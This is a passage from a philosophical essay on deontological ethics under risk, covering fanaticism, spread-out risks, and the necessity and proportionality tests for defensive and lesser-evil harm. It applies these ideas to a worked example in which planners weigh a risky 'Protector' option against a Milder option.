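Deontologists hold that it is sometimes wrong to bring about the best outcome. Seth Lazar's *Duty and Doubt* gives the example of neglecting your own children so that more children elsewhere get loving care. Some deontologists doubt that multiplying by probabilities makes sense for duties like the duty to care for your own children.

*Action, Deontology, and Risk* (Tenenbaum 2017) starts with cases that seem to support multiplication. A truck driver wants to take a short cut across farmland where children often play, and he would not see them from his cab. He may not do this just to sell his wheat. When the children are on holiday, and so more likely to be there, it is wrong even if he is carrying food to a famine. But at harvest time, when a strictly enforced rule keeps the children away, he plausibly ought to drive across with the food.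 If the famine then gets worse, his duty to do so can't get weaker.

These verdicts change with the probabilities. Tenenbaum thinks they support only the principle that if an act is permissible because it is likely to achieve something, then an act that differs only in being more likely to achieve it is permissible too. Many rules satisfy this principle without multiplying the seriousness of each possible wrong by its chance of happening.

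Multiplying value by probability suits an investor, who wants as much of one thing as possible and so has a quantity to average. Tenenbaum's deontologist thinks the prohibition on killing governs what people intentionally do, rather than telling them to keep the number of killings low. In his view, risk changes which acts are open to them. A driver who crosses an apparently empty field at harvest time is doing something different from what a killer does, rather than a small fraction of it, and the question is whether that different act is permissible.

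On this approach, planners who can't know that the protector will work don't have the option of saving 100,000 people, even with its value discounted for uncertainty. They can only create something dangerous in the hope that it will save people. This explains why "it saves 9,000 lives" can sound like a trick. But Tenenbaum also accepts that likelihood can sometimes determine whether an act is permissible, though he typically avoids numerical probabilities. That works well enough for the farmland case, where the risk is either obvious or remote. It gives less guidance to planners who want to know whether a 1% chance of disaster is acceptable when a 3% chance would not be.

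Lazar's *In Dubious Battle*, by contrast, rejects thresholds for killing under uncertainty and argues for fitting the ethics of killing into decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty. He and his co-authors have since tried to build a version of decision theory that deontologists can use. For each action and each possible state of the world, they assign a number to how strongly the agent's reasons would support the action in that state. They multiply each number by the probability of that state and add up the results for each action.

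The numbers measure the strength of reasons rather than the amount of good, so they can reflect rights. Turning the trolley and releasing lethal gas can get different scores even though each saves five people and kills one. This answers part of Tenenbaum's objection, because the deontologist now has something to average, but it doesn't fully explain why the strength of a reason against killing should be exactly proportional to the chance of killing. Lazar and his co-authors call proportionality a reasonable starting point and cite the success of decision theory in fields such as insurance and engineering. That success is encouraging, but it may not settle the matter for deontologists, because insurers are mostly trying to maximise something.

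Under ordinary decision theory, the agent must choose the action with the highest total. Deontologists can't accept this, because they think people may sometimes do less than the best. So Lazar and his co-authors allow an agent to pass over a better action when it would require an unreasonable sacrifice from her, or when it is better only because it benefits her. Neither exception applies in Trolley. The bystander sacrifices nothing by turning the trolley, so if that is the better action, he has to do it. But most people think he may also leave the switch alone, so the theory must also let an agent decline to harm people even when harming them is the lesser evil.

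That revision matters a lot for the planners because the protector would mainly endanger other people, so they couldn't cite their own sacrifice as a reason not to create it. If the Protector option scored highest, the unrevised rule would oblige them to create it, while the revised rule would permit them to refuse in order to avoid endangering innocent people.

### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

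Suppose an action will certainly kill ten innocent people as a side effect. In one version it has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people, and in another a one-in-a-million chance of saving 100 million. The expected number of people saved is 100 in both versions, so someone who discounts benefits strictly by their probability must treat the two alike.

The two kinds of action feel different, and repetition suggests one reason. If people take 1,000 independent actions of the 10% kind, they kill 10,000 people and almost certainly save roughly 100,000. If they take 1,000 actions of the one-in-a-million kind, they kill just as many, and there is a 99.9% chance that they save nobody. They would need to act almost 700,000 times, killing nearly 7 million people, to have an even chance of at least one success. The usual reassurance that gambles with a good expected value pay off in the long run means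 little if nobody will live long enough to see the payoff.

Philosophers call the general objection fanaticism. For any harm and any chance of success, however small, someone can describe a benefit large enough that the expected value favours causing the harm. Counting only people now alive limits how large that benefit can be, but counting people who might live in the future removes almost all of that limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of saving 10¹⁵ future lives is worth a million expected lives. Even if each killing had to save five expected lives, that chance would justify killing 200,000 people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, one of the main doubts about using expected utility in ethics is that it may give implausible weight to tiny chances of astronomical outcomes, such as human extinction.

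The best reply to the fanaticism objection is that the obvious remedy, ignoring any possibility whose probability is below some cut-off, has serious problems of its own. Barrington (2022) argues in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who use a cut-off will act differently depending on how someone describes the world. For example, the protector's 1% chance of disaster might consist of 10,000 different malfunctions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Planners with a cut-off of one in 100,000 could ignore every malfunction and conclude that the protector was perfectly safe. Barrington also objects that agents stop caring about differences in probability among the possibilities they ignore. If a cheap repair made a malfunction a thousand times less likely, planners who had already excluded that malfunction would see no reason to make the repair.

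So a probability cut-off can hide real danger, but it doesn't follow that anyone should kill people for a one-in-a-million chance of a benefit. A rights theorist could discount unlikely benefits more steeply than in proportion to their probability, without ignoring them entirely. This handles the comparison between 1,000 people and 100 million, but it doesn't defeat fanaticism, because a large enough benefit would still outweigh the steeper discount. To block fanaticism altogether, she would have to say that saving additional lives eventually adds almost no value, which is hard to justify to the people whose lives are at stake.

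Much of the discomfort probably comes from how little evidence there is for very small probabilities. Planners can have reasonable grounds for putting a chance at about 10%, but they rarely have any for choosing between one in a million and one in a billion, and that choice changes the expected benefit a thousandfold. The Protector option as described doesn't depend on such small chances. It would if the planners also counted a tiny chance that their protector would save all future generations. They would then have to count the chance that such a powerful agent would destroy those generations, and they would have no good way of telling which chance was larger.

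### Small risks to many people

Suppose one project will certainly kill ten known people, and another will expose each of 100,000 people to an independent one-in-10,000 risk of death. Each project has ten expected deaths. Many people find the second easier to justify, and societies accept roughly this kind of risk from traffic, although they would never select ten pedestrians to die so that others could drive.

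One explanation is that each of the 100,000 has only a weak complaint, since her own risk is tiny and she may gain more than she risks, while the ten known people have the strongest possible complaint. If moral constraints protect individuals, as Aboodi and colleagues hold, a planner should compare these complaints one by one instead of adding up the deaths. Another explanation, from Lazar's *Risky Killing*, is that killing an innocent person is worse, other things being equal, the riskier the action was, because a killer who takes a higher risk shows more disrespect for the victim's interests and does more to undermine the victim's security. If that is right, the ten deaths in the spread-out project are less serious wrongs even after they have happened.

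But not knowing who the victims will be can't make all the difference. The chance that the spread-out project kills no one is about one in 22,000, so its planners can be practically certain that people will die. Suppose a clerk could identify the victims the day before the project starts. If spreading the risk made the deaths easy to justify, the clerk's discovery would turn a permissible project into a grave wrong without changing what happens to anyone, and the planners would have an incentive to keep him from looking. It seems that spreading a risk makes it somewhat easier to justify, but the expected toll still counts.

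This supports the Protector option only to a limited extent. A 1% risk of death is a hundred times larger than a risk of one in 10,000, and each of the 100,000 people can reasonably object to bearing it unless the catastrophe threatens her too.

The protector's risk is also all-or-nothing, meaning that it would kill everyone in the group or no one. If instead each person faced an independent 1% risk, about 1,000 would almost certainly die. Each person is in equal danger either way, but the planners can honestly hope to kill nobody only in the all-or-nothing case. On the other hand, the community would survive losing 1,000 people but not losing everyone, so counting expected deaths may understate how bad the all-or-nothing risk is. The catastrophe is all-or-nothing too, so the planners would have to make the same correction to it, which would increase the protector's benefit along with its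 harm.

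## Comparing an action with less harmful means

The Protector option meets the necessity requirement only if its extra benefit over the Milder option justifies its extra danger. Philosophers have studied this requirement mainly in self-defence, where most of the people harmed are attackers, so the planners have to check that it still works when every victim is innocent.

### From least harm to a trade-off

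The most detailed analysis is Seth Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012). Lazar starts with the ordinary view that a defensive harm is necessary if the defender cannot avert the threat with less harm to the attacker. He thinks this view fails in harder cases and revises it several times.

He first asks whose harm counts. Suppose the defender can stop the attacker by shooting her in the arm or in the leg. Either wound would be equally bad for her, but a shot at her leg might also hit a bystander. The defender should aim at her arm, yet a definition of necessity that mentions only harm to the attacker treats the two shots alike. Proportionality may not rule out the riskier shot either. If the defender is protecting nine other people as well as himself, some risk to a bystander may be proportionate, but imposing it is still wrong when the other shot would save the same ten people.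 So necessity has to cover everyone the defender might harm.

The comparison should not count harms to attackers and bystanders equally. Suppose a defender can stop an attacker by shooting him in the arm or the leg, but shooting at the leg would also injure a bystander. Even if the arm wound would be worse than the leg wound and the bystander's injury combined, the defender should aim at the arm, because the bystander has nothing to do with the threat. Lazar therefore weights harms morally when judging necessity. He also considers the risk of harm, as a reasonable person with the defender's evidence would judge it, rather than the harm that actually results. A defender who shoots at the leg to avoid killing his attacker, but happens to sever an artery, has therefore not violated necessity.

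The definition now requires the defender to choose whichever option could avert the threat at the least risk of weighted harm. This works only if all the options are equally likely to succeed. Suppose the defender has a 0.9 chance of survival if he shoots the attacker dead and a 0.5 chance if he disarms her, which would break one of her ribs. The definition requires him to disarm her, because that *could* avert the threat and does less harm. It would require this even if his chance of survival were only 0.1, so it gives almost no weight to his life.

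One remedy is to consider only options with a sufficiently high chance of success, but any particular figure would be arbitrary. Lazar tries using proportionality to set the limit. The defender may maximise his chance of survival as long as the harm stays proportionate, and a milder option rules out a harsher one only if its chance of success is equal or better. Under this rule, he may shoot when disarming has a 0.5 chance of success, which seems right. But he may also kill the attacker instead of breaking her rib when disarming has a 0.85 chance, just to raise his chance of survival by 0.05. Lazar finds it implausible to discount her interests so heavily. Changing "equal or better" to "similar or better" doesn't solve the problem, because the same kind of counterexample arises wherever the cutoff for similarity is set.

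These rejected rules would have opposite results. If the planners had to use the least harmful means that could prevent the catastrophe, they could never choose the Protector option over the Milder option, even if the Milder option left a 9% chance of catastrophe. If they had to consider only alternatives with an equal or better chance of success, the Protector option would pass automatically, because no other option reduces the chance of catastrophe to 1%. Neither rule requires the planners to consider how much more protection they would get by accepting the extra danger.

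Under Lazar's final test, the defender compares each harmful option with every less harmful alternative, one pair at a time. He works out how much more weighted harm the harsher option risks and how much more harm it is likely to prevent. The harsher option satisfies necessity only if the extra protection justifies the extra harm in every comparison. A 0.4 improvement in his chance of survival may justify killing an attacker rather than breaking her rib, but a 0.05 improvement probably would not. Harm to the defender counts too. If disarming her would work just as well but leave him with a broken arm, he has to decide whether avoiding that injury justifies killing her.

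### Pairs of numbers

Lazar illustrates the test with pairs of numbers. The first number is the weighted harm an option inflicts, and the second is the weighted harm it averts. If the defender can choose [10, 10] or [11, 10], the second option is unnecessary on any definition, because it inflicts an extra unit of harm for no benefit. If he can choose [10, 10] or [15, 14], the second option averts four more units of harm but inflicts five more. One of those five units is superfluous, so Lazar rejects the option for the same reason.

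His numbers are not quite ideal because, on his own definition, [15, 14] is also disproportionate. It inflicts more weighted harm than it averts, so the defender could reject it without considering the alternative. A choice between [5, 10] and [10, 14] separates the two requirements better. Both options are proportionate, but the second again inflicts five more units of harm to avert four more. It would be acceptable if it were the only way to stop the threat, but it is unnecessary because the first option is available.

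More than one option can pass the test, because each is compared only with less harmful ones. Lazar imagines a defender who can shoot his attacker dead, behead her with a samurai sword, disarm her by breaking her arm, or do nothing. Beheading and disarming are equally likely to work, and shooting is more likely to work than either. Disarming passes because saving his life justifies breaking her arm. Shooting also passes if its greater reliability justifies killing her. Beheading fails because disarming is just as effective and much less harmful. The defender may then shoot or disarm her, and if he is especially reluctant to kill, he may accept the greater risk to himself of disarming her.

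An action that passes the necessity test also passes the proportionality test whenever one of the alternatives is harmless. Necessity is tested by comparing the action with each alternative, weighing the extra harm it inflicts against the extra harm it averts. When the alternative is harmless, the extra harm is all the harm the action inflicts or averts, and comparing those totals is the proportionality test. The reverse does not hold, because an action can be better than doing nothing but worse than another option.

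The guarantee can fail when every option is harmful. In another of Lazar's cases, an attacker is about to break the wrist of a defender whose foot is on a pressure pad. If the defender keeps his foot there, a dart will kill the attacker, and if he lifts it, a different dart will put the attacker in hospital for a year. Lifting his foot satisfies necessity because his only alternative is worse, but a year in hospital is out of proportion to a broken wrist. Lazar thinks the defender should lift his foot anyway, as the lesser evil rather than as justified self-defence. The planners are not in this position, since they can still do nothing, but people might be if they had already created a dangerous protector and could neither leave it running nor shut it down safely.

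### The Protector option against the Milder option

Lazar designed his test for harm to attackers, but he thinks harm to innocent people probably also has to pass it to be justified as the lesser evil. He suspects that passing may even be enough to justify such harm. He expects few such harms to pass, because harm to an innocent person carries so much weight.

To apply the test, the planners need to choose a weight. Suppose they count each death they inflict five times as much as each death they prevent. The comparisons are then as follows.

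| Comparison | Extra deaths inflicted | Weighted by five | Extra deaths averted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder option against doing nothing | 100 | 500 | 7,000 | Passes |
| Protector option against doing nothing | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9,000 | Passes |
| Protector option against Milder option | 900 | 4,500 | 2,000 | Fails |

The Protector option is proportionate, but it fails the necessity test because the Milder option averts 7,000 of the 9,000 deaths. The planners would inflict 900 more deaths, which carry a total weight of 4,500, to prevent another 2,000.

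The result depends on how much weight inflicted deaths get relative to averted ones. The two options break even at a weight of 2,000 divided by 900, or about 2.2. A simple consequentialist would use a weight of 1, which favors the Protector option because it inflicts 900 more deaths but averts 2,000 more. The expected number of deaths from all causes is 2,000 with the Protector option and 3,100 with the Milder option. Strictly, both options pass Lazar's test at a weight of 1, so necessity alone would let the planners choose either. The consequentialist requires the Protector option because she thinks the planners must do what is best.

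With a weight of 2.2, an agent may kill one person to save three but not to save two. Many people who would turn a trolley from three people towards one may accept that weight. But the planners would be creating a new danger, and Thomson's verdict that a hospital may not release lethal fumes to save five patients suggests a weight above five for that kind of killing. If the weight is above nine, the protector is not even proportionate. If it is between about 2.2 and nine, the protector is better than doing nothing but still impermissible while the Milder option is available.

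The planners might also doubt the other figures. At a weight of five, the protector has to avert at least 4,500 more deaths than the Milder option to make up for its extra danger. Since the protector averts 9,000, it would break even only if the Milder option averted no more than 4,500, leaving at least a 5.5% chance of catastrophe, nearly twice the 3% the planners assumed. The protector would also break even if the planners halved its own chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5%. It would then inflict only 400 more expected deaths than the Milder option, and the weighted total of 2,000 would equal the extra benefit.

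The comparison is more complicated if both options endanger the same 100,000 people whom the catastrophe threatens. Each person's risk of death would be about 2% with the protector and about 3.1% with the Milder option. Everyone would be safer with the protector, so it is odd to reject it for their sake by giving extra weight to one of the ways they might die. In *The Limits of Self-Defense*, McMahan describes a similar choice, in which a third party can prevent some members of a group from being harmed only by harming fewer people as a side effect, either in the same group or in another. He thinks the action wrongs its victims in both cases, but wrongs them less if they belong to the group it was meant to protect, since each of them could regard it as done for her sake.

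This supports a lower weight when the people at risk are also the people protected. If that weight is below about 2.2, the Protector option passes. When the protector endangers outsiders, the planners have no such reason to lower the weight, because they would be putting other people in danger to reduce their own community's risk by two points.

### When necessity rules out the best option

McMahan reached a similar view of necessity independently of Lazar. He criticizes the traditional understanding that a defensive act is unnecessary only if some alternative would cause less harm and be at least as likely to succeed. He thinks comparing means of averting a threat in this way can exclude the morally best option.

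His clearest case involves ten culpable attackers who are about to kill 100 innocent people. A third party could either kill all ten attackers, which has a 99% chance of saving everyone, or kill just one, which is certain to save everyone but would also kill two innocent bystanders as a side effect. The first plan seems clearly better. The third party should accept a 1% chance of failure rather than kill two bystanders, even though killing them as a side effect of saving 100 people may be proportionate. But on the traditional understanding, the first plan is unnecessary, because the second is more likely to work and kills three people instead of ten.

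McMahan concludes that necessity should require the option with the morally best trade-off between the harm it prevents and the harm it causes. His objection therefore counts against planners who say that the Protector option must be necessary because nothing else is as effective, but not against Lazar's test, which already allows that trade-off.

McMahan also rejects the simpler view that harming liable people is always preferable to harming innocent ones. If a woman can save her life either by killing a culpable attacker or by giving a bystander a painful bruise, she should bruise the bystander, because the amount of harm matters as well as who suffers it.

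He suggests making these comparisons by setting aside the option of submitting to the threat, treating the less harmful defence as the default, and asking whether the greater harm would be proportionate as a way of avoiding whatever the default leaves in place. Suppose a victim can either kill her attacker or incapacitate him in a way that leaves her with a bruise. Since either defence would save her life, killing him would only spare her the bruise, and nobody may kill for that. For the planners, the Milder option becomes the default. They can no longer cite the full 10% chance of catastrophe, because they can reduce it to 3% without the protector. They have to ask whether reducing it further, from 3% to 1%, is worth an extra 900 expected deaths.

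With more than two options, McMahan would take the least harmful as the default and replace it with any option that proves better. He admits that option A may be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C, because something may matter in the last comparison that did not matter in the others. The planners avoid this problem if they use one fixed weight, since each option then has a single total. It could arise if the weight changed from pair to pair, for example because two of the options endanger the same people and a third endangers others.

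McMahan and Lazar also differ slightly about how much freedom the test leaves. Both let a victim accept a worse outcome for herself to spare her attacker. But McMahan suspects that a third party with a duty to defend her may not make that choice on her behalf if the better defence would be no greater burden to him. This could matter at a weight of 1, where the Protector option and the Milder option both satisfy Lazar's test. If the planners owe the population protection, they may not be free to choose the less effective option just because they would rather not cause deaths themselves. However, McMahan's suspicion concerns sparing a culpable attacker, while planners who decline to create a protector are sparing innocent people.

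### A more permissive standard

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and the Necessity Condition*, thinks Lazar asks too much of defenders. He adapts a standard from German law, under which a defender first identifies the means that a reasonable person in his situation would expect to provide a safe, immediate and conclusive defence. If there are none, the defender considers those that promise the best results available. He must then use one of the mildest means in that group. He may choose a milder, riskier means outside that group, but does not have to. So a defender whose chance of survival is 0.9 if he shoots and 0.85 if he disarms his attacker may shoot, even though disarming is less harmful.

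Lazar calls such a heavy discount on the attacker's interests implausible, and Steinhoff replies that Lazar gives no argument for this. Steinhoff imagines a victim who is almost certain to survive an attack if he kills the attacker and has a 99% chance of surviving if he uses a taser. If the law required the taser, about one innocent victim would die in every hundred such attacks. Most people think a defender may kill a hundred culpable attackers if that is the only way to save his life, so Steinhoff asks why he may not kill one to avoid a 1% chance of death.

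This is a good argument against anyone who accepts the premise about the hundred attackers. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people are reluctant to accept that one person may kill any number of attackers, especially when the attackers are not fully culpable. Someone who thinks there is a limit can also reject the smaller trade.

The argument fails if the person killed is innocent and poses no threat. If a man could remove a 1% risk to his life only by killing a bystander, then under a rule permitting this, a hundred bystanders would die for each life saved. Steinhoff does not defend such a rule. He extends his permissive standard to innocent attackers who threaten life or limb, although he thinks a defender should retreat from them when it is safe. But he holds that self-defence justifies harming only attackers, and that harming bystanders needs a separate justification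 that weighs the evils on each side. He adds that German law does not require citizens to give up their lives to save others, even many others.

The planners cannot use Steinhoff's standard because the protector's potential victims are not attackers, although the Protector option would easily satisfy it as the most effective means available. His reason for requiring necessity in self-defence also counts against them. He thinks defenders must avoid unnecessary force even against apparent murderers because they might be mistaken and harm someone innocent, and the planners already know that anyone their protector kills will be innocent.

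Another of Steinhoff's objections to Lazar does affect the planners. Lazar's test refers to what a reasonable agent would judge to be justified, and reasonable people disagree about that, so Steinhoff says the test is compatible with his own harsher view. The running example supports him, because the planners can't get a verdict from the test without choosing a weight for the deaths they would cause, and the verdict changes at a weight of about 2.2. They can still use the test to find out what they disagree about. If two planners have the same estimates but reach different verdicts, they must be giving different weights to those deaths.

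### A lesser evil or the least evil

Forbidding an action that does much more good than harm may seem too demanding. Kimberly Ferzan raised this issue for criminal law in a 2015 Jotwell review of Adam Hosein's chapter on whether people may defend themselves against justified aggressors. She asked whether someone who relies on a lesser-evil defence must have chosen the least evil available, or only a lesser evil than doing nothing.

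One of her examples is a man who drives a sick friend to hospital dangerously fast. The friend is ill enough to justify the risk to pedestrians, but the driver could have called an ambulance, which would have put them in less danger. In another, a bystander can turn a trolley away from five people onto either of two tracks. One stranger is on the first track, and two people he despises are on the second. He is willing to save the five only if he can kill the two. Killing the two is a lesser evil than letting five people die, but it is not the least evil option. It seems strange to condemn him for an act that leaves three more people alive than if he had walked away, but it also seems strange that he may kill two people when killing one would have saved the same five.

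Hosein's answer, as Ferzan describes it, relies on a principle of just beneficence. Someone who intervenes to help, and so decides who will be harmed, must distribute that harm as justice requires and should bear the burdens of his own beneficence rather than shift them to others. The bystander may not choose the second track out of spite, and Ferzan thinks Hosein would let the two people on it use force against the bystander to send the trolley towards the one person. Ferzan isn't sure that Hosein's principles best explain these intuitions. She suspects that killing the two was never justified, which would mean that causing a lesser evil isn't justified when the least evil is available.

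That seems the better view of the trolley case, because the second death achieves nothing. The Protector option is harder to judge because the extra deaths it causes bring extra protection. If the planners count all deaths equally, the Protector option is the least evil, with 2,000 expected deaths against 3,100 for the Milder option. If they give a weight of five to the deaths they inflict, the total is 6,000 for the Protector option, 3,500 for the Milder option and 10,000 for doing nothing. Both options are then lesser evils than doing nothing, and the Milder option is the least evil. A law that required only a lesser evil would permit the Protector option and let the planners ignore the Milder option, however good it was.

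Under just beneficence, it would also matter who bears the danger, which these totals leave out. If the planners could confine the protector's danger to the community it protects, or take on more of it themselves, they would have a reason to do so even if the expected number of deaths stayed the same.

### Why unnecessary harm wrongs its victim

When a defender uses more force than he needs, his attacker seems to have a complaint. This is puzzling, because the attacker is supposed to have lost the right not to suffer defensive harm.

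Internalists hold that necessity is part of liability. A person can be liable only to harm that is necessary, so an attacker keeps his right against any harm beyond that. McMahan defends this view with a case in which a man charges at his victim with a meat cleaver. She has one bullet and could stop him by shooting him in one leg, but she waits until his legs line up and shoots him through both. If she had had two bullets, stopped him with the first and then fired the second into his other leg, the second shot would plainly have wronged him. McMahan sees no morally significant difference between injuring both legs with two bullets and doing so with one.

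Internalism implies that a would-be murderer is not liable to be killed if his victim could safely walk away. If she decides to kill him anyway, he seems to be permitted to kill her in self-defence, which is an awkward result. McMahan replies that the murderer is still more responsible for the situation than she is, so his right to defend himself is limited. He might be allowed to injure her hand by knocking the gun from it, but not to kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this reply on the ground that the victim's own choice made some harm unavoidable. The murderer may be more blameworthy, but it does not follow that he is more responsible for the threat she now poses to him.

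Externalists say that liability depends on what the attacker has done, not on the defender's other options. Steinhoff imagines that Frank tries to kill you because he dislikes your nose, and you shoot him in the chest when a taser would have stopped him just as well. If Frank complained about excessive force, you could fairly reply that he is in no position to complain. Steinhoff thinks the shooting does not violate Frank's rights but is still unjustified, for the precautionary reason he gives for necessity in general.

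Externalism is less attractive when the attacker is not to blame. Suppose a homeowner reasonably mistakes an innocent visitor for an escaped murderer and threatens his life. If the visitor could step aside but kills her instead, he seems to wrong her, and it is not enough to call her death regrettable. Steinhoff can accept this about attackers who are innocent in the way that someone acting under the influence of a drug is, because he thinks they lose only their right against necessary force. Externalists who treat all attackers alike have more trouble accepting it.

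Joanna Firth and Jonathan Quong take a position between these two. They agree with externalists that an attacker forfeits his ordinary right against defensive harm, but they think he keeps a humanitarian right that others not seriously harm him when they can avoid it without sacrificing much. This explains why even a culpable attacker can have a complaint about unnecessary force, and why he has no such complaint when sparing him would require a large sacrifice.

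Quong later explained necessity through the duty to rescue. On this view, everyone, including a wrongdoer, has a right to be rescued from serious harm if the burden on the rescuer is moderate, and a victim who could walk away but kills her attacker has failed to rescue him. Fabre (2021), in *Harming, Rescuing and the Necessity Constraint on Defensive Force*, objects that killing the attacker is not the same as failing to save him. She also thinks the view may contradict itself. The attacker has forfeited his right that the victim not kill him, but if rescuing him just means not killing him, his right to be rescued restores the right he forfeited.

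Fabre notes that Firth and Quong's original version avoids the first of these problems because it treats the right to be rescued and the right not to suffer avoidable harm as separate claims. But it assumes that an attacker keeps the second right, which externalists deny. The humanitarian view gives the most plausible verdicts, but it seems to need a better explanation of why this right survives when the others do not.

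The protector's victims were never liable to be killed, so none of these theories is needed to show that they have been wronged. If the option fails the necessity condition, the planners have no lesser-evil justification for infringing the victims' ordinary right not to be killed, even though the extra deaths would serve a purpose. McMahan considers whether someone who negligently threatens to paralyse another person might be liable to be killed to improve his victim's chances by 0.1%, since his death would at least achieve something. He doubts it, and the suggestion applies only to people who are responsible for a threat.

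The humanitarian right would be a weak basis for the victims' complaint because it applies only when respecting it imposes a small burden. The Milder option would burden the planners little, but it would add 2,000 expected deaths from the catastrophe among other people. The ordinary right not to be killed does not lapse just because respecting it imposes a large burden. The planners have to show that the burden is large enough to override the right, and at a weight of five, 2,000 expected deaths are not enough.

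## Which alternatives count

When the planners give the deaths they inflict a weight of five, the Protector option fails only because the Milder option is available. So anyone who favours the Protector option has a reason to argue that the Milder option isn't a real alternative. They might argue that nobody knew about it, that there is no time for it, or that it is another agency's job. They might also argue that the planners know they would never carry it out, or that the planners have already let it lapse.

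### Ability and evidence

An alternative has to be something the agent can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who could harmlessly knock out his attacker with an expert karate chop. If he has never learned karate, the chop doesn't make a harsher defence unnecessary. His body could in some sense make the movement, and he might do it by luck, but he can't do it just by deciding to. Similarly, some set of ordinary measures might stop every catastrophe and hurt nobody, but the planners can't choose those measures if they have no idea which ones they are.

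Ignorance can also exclude an option that would be easy to take. In Lazar's *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, a defender can either shoot his attacker dead or press a button hidden under his desk, which would raise an impenetrable barrier between them. He doesn't know about the button, and nobody could expect him to. Lazar thinks that shooting satisfies necessity, so his test refers to the defender's evidence rather than to the actual risks of each option. A test based on those risks would wrongly count shooting as unnecessary, because pressing the button would risk less harm.

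Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, reaches a similar conclusion. A hired killer creeps up on a cowboy, who sees him in a mirror at the last moment, turns and shoots him. It later emerges that the killer had a rare condition that made him flee in panic whenever anyone said "Boo". Steinhoff finds it absurd that, if this made the shooting unjustified, the killer would have been entitled to shoot back and his family could sue for wrongful killing.

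Lazar adds that a test using all the facts would forbid almost every lethal defence, since there is nearly always some precise shot that would disable the attacker without killing her. Defenders know that such a shot usually exists but don't know which one it is. That ignorance excuses a defender who has to fire immediately, but it is a weaker excuse for planners with months to spare, because knowing that a milder option probably exists gives them a reason to look for it.

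Lazar leaves open when evidence counts as available. If it includes only what an agent already knows, he can make a harsh option count as necessary by refusing to look under the desk. But including everything he could have discovered demands too much, since a man with ten seconds to live would have to search the room. It seems more reasonable to require as much searching as the stakes justify, given how long the search would take and how likely it is to succeed.

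The running example gives a rough idea of how much that is. Suppose the 10% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over ten years, the protector's own risk arises only when the planners create it, and they don't yet know about the Milder option. At a weight of five, creating the protector at once has a net value of 4,000 (9,000 deaths averted minus 5,000). The Milder option would have a net value of 6,500. Delaying the protector for a month to search adds about 75 expected deaths, which is worthwhile if the chance of finding the Milder option is above about 3%. Searching for a year adds about 900 expected deaths, so the chance of finding it would have to be about one in three.

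Planners who haven't spent a month looking can hardly claim to know of no alternative. But the duty to search has limits. Someone can always suggest another year of study, and if planners found nothing in the last year, the next is probably less promising.

### Waiting until the threat is imminent

Many legal codes permit self-defence only against an attack that is under way or imminent. This requirement rules out force when there may still be time for an alternative. Critics say that imminence matters only as a sign that force is necessary, and that necessary force should be permissible even if the attack is not imminent.

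In *Targeted Killing and the Imminence Requirement*, Christopher illustrates the problem with a scene from a Western. A sheepherder faces a gunslinger who plainly intends to kill him, but he is not allowed to draw until the gunslinger does. Because this gives the aggressor a head start, the sheepherder has an effective right of self-defence only if he is substantially faster, and most aggressors choose slower victims. Christopher also discusses Judy Norman, who shot her husband in his sleep after he had horrifically abused her for twenty years. Her claim of self-defence failed because the threat was not imminent.

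He argues that the requirement also permits force that is unnecessary. An attacker who is pulling a trigger clearly poses an imminent threat, but force would be unnecessary if the gun were a toy or were going to jam. This argument is less persuasive, because the victim can't know that the gun is a toy. Shooting back would still be necessary on the evidence-relative standard that suits the hidden button case.

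Joshua Dressler defends the imminence requirement by arguing that people are bad at predicting distant attacks, while an imminent attack leaves almost no risk of factual error. Christopher replies that this argument would justify an even stricter rule, under which victims had to wait for the attack to start. He thinks that if the stricter rule is unacceptable because it excludes genuine cases of self-defence, the imminence rule is unacceptable too. But a lawmaker could reasonably think that the imminence rule best balances the risk of mistaken killings against the risk of leaving victims helpless. That would make it a sensible legal rule, but it would not make it a basic moral principle.

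Others think imminence matters in itself. Kimberly Ferzan argues that self-defence is a right to respond to aggression, and that an imminent attack is what makes someone an aggressor. George Fletcher and Jens David Ohlin say that a private person may use force only when the state can't protect her, and that there must be a public sign that it can't. Christopher thinks that in both arguments imminence still serves as evidence of who the aggressor is, and that a confession could provide that evidence too.

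Steinhoff has a better defence, because he doesn't claim that people must always wait. His permissive standard of necessity applies only when an attack is under way or imminent. He thinks force against a more distant threat can still be justifiable under what German law calls justifying emergency. The standards there are stricter for the person using force, and Steinhoff thinks her target may sometimes fight back. His view therefore avoids the objection that it would have required Judy Norman to wait until she was helpless. A critic could still say that the stricter standards make sense mainly because someone facing a distant threat has more time to find alternatives, in which case necessity does explain the difference.

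The permissive standard covers only harm to attackers, so it wouldn't apply to the planners even if a catastrophe were imminent. In their case, timing matters because it affects their options.

### Last resort and the value of delay

Just war theory has a related requirement that war be a last resort. Eamon Aloyo, in *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort* (2015), argues that theorists should abandon this requirement because following it can harm innocent people more than going to war would. For example, economic sanctions might kill more civilians than a short war, and a government that had to try sanctions first would then do more harm.

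Aloyo's objection works against any rule that ranks options by type or requires leaders to try them in a fixed order, but not against necessity, which compares the expected harm of sanctions with the expected harm of war. A defender of last resort could say that the phrase only ever meant this comparison, but then last resort adds nothing to necessity. The planners therefore don't have to try every ordinary measure, some of which might be both harmful and useless, before considering a protector.

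Delay can still be very valuable when an action is hard to undo. Suppose the planners can prepare the protector but create it only if they learn that a catastrophe is coming, and that the warning is reliable and arrives in time. There is a 90% chance that they never create it, so the expected number of deaths it causes falls from 1,000 to 100, while it still averts 9,000. The Milder option also causes 100 deaths but averts only 7,000. Holding the protector in reserve would therefore beat the Milder option, even though creating it immediately loses to it.

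That result depends on some generous assumptions. If the warning comes too late, the planners lose much of the benefit, and if false warnings are common, they will create the protector when there is no catastrophe to prevent. Preparations could also be dangerous, for example if someone steals the plans. But "create it now" and "create it if we have to" are still different options, and planners who defend the first have to explain why they reject the second.

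Delay can also eliminate milder options. If ordinary measures take five years to build, and planners do nothing until a catastrophe is imminent, only the protector can still help. A strict imminence rule that covered every protective measure would make this worse by forbidding mild precautions while they could still work. It usually makes sense to begin mild, slow measures early and postpone harsh, irreversible ones. Planners might have to reverse that order if the chance to create a protector were about to disappear, but they would need evidence that it was.

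### Options that belong to other people

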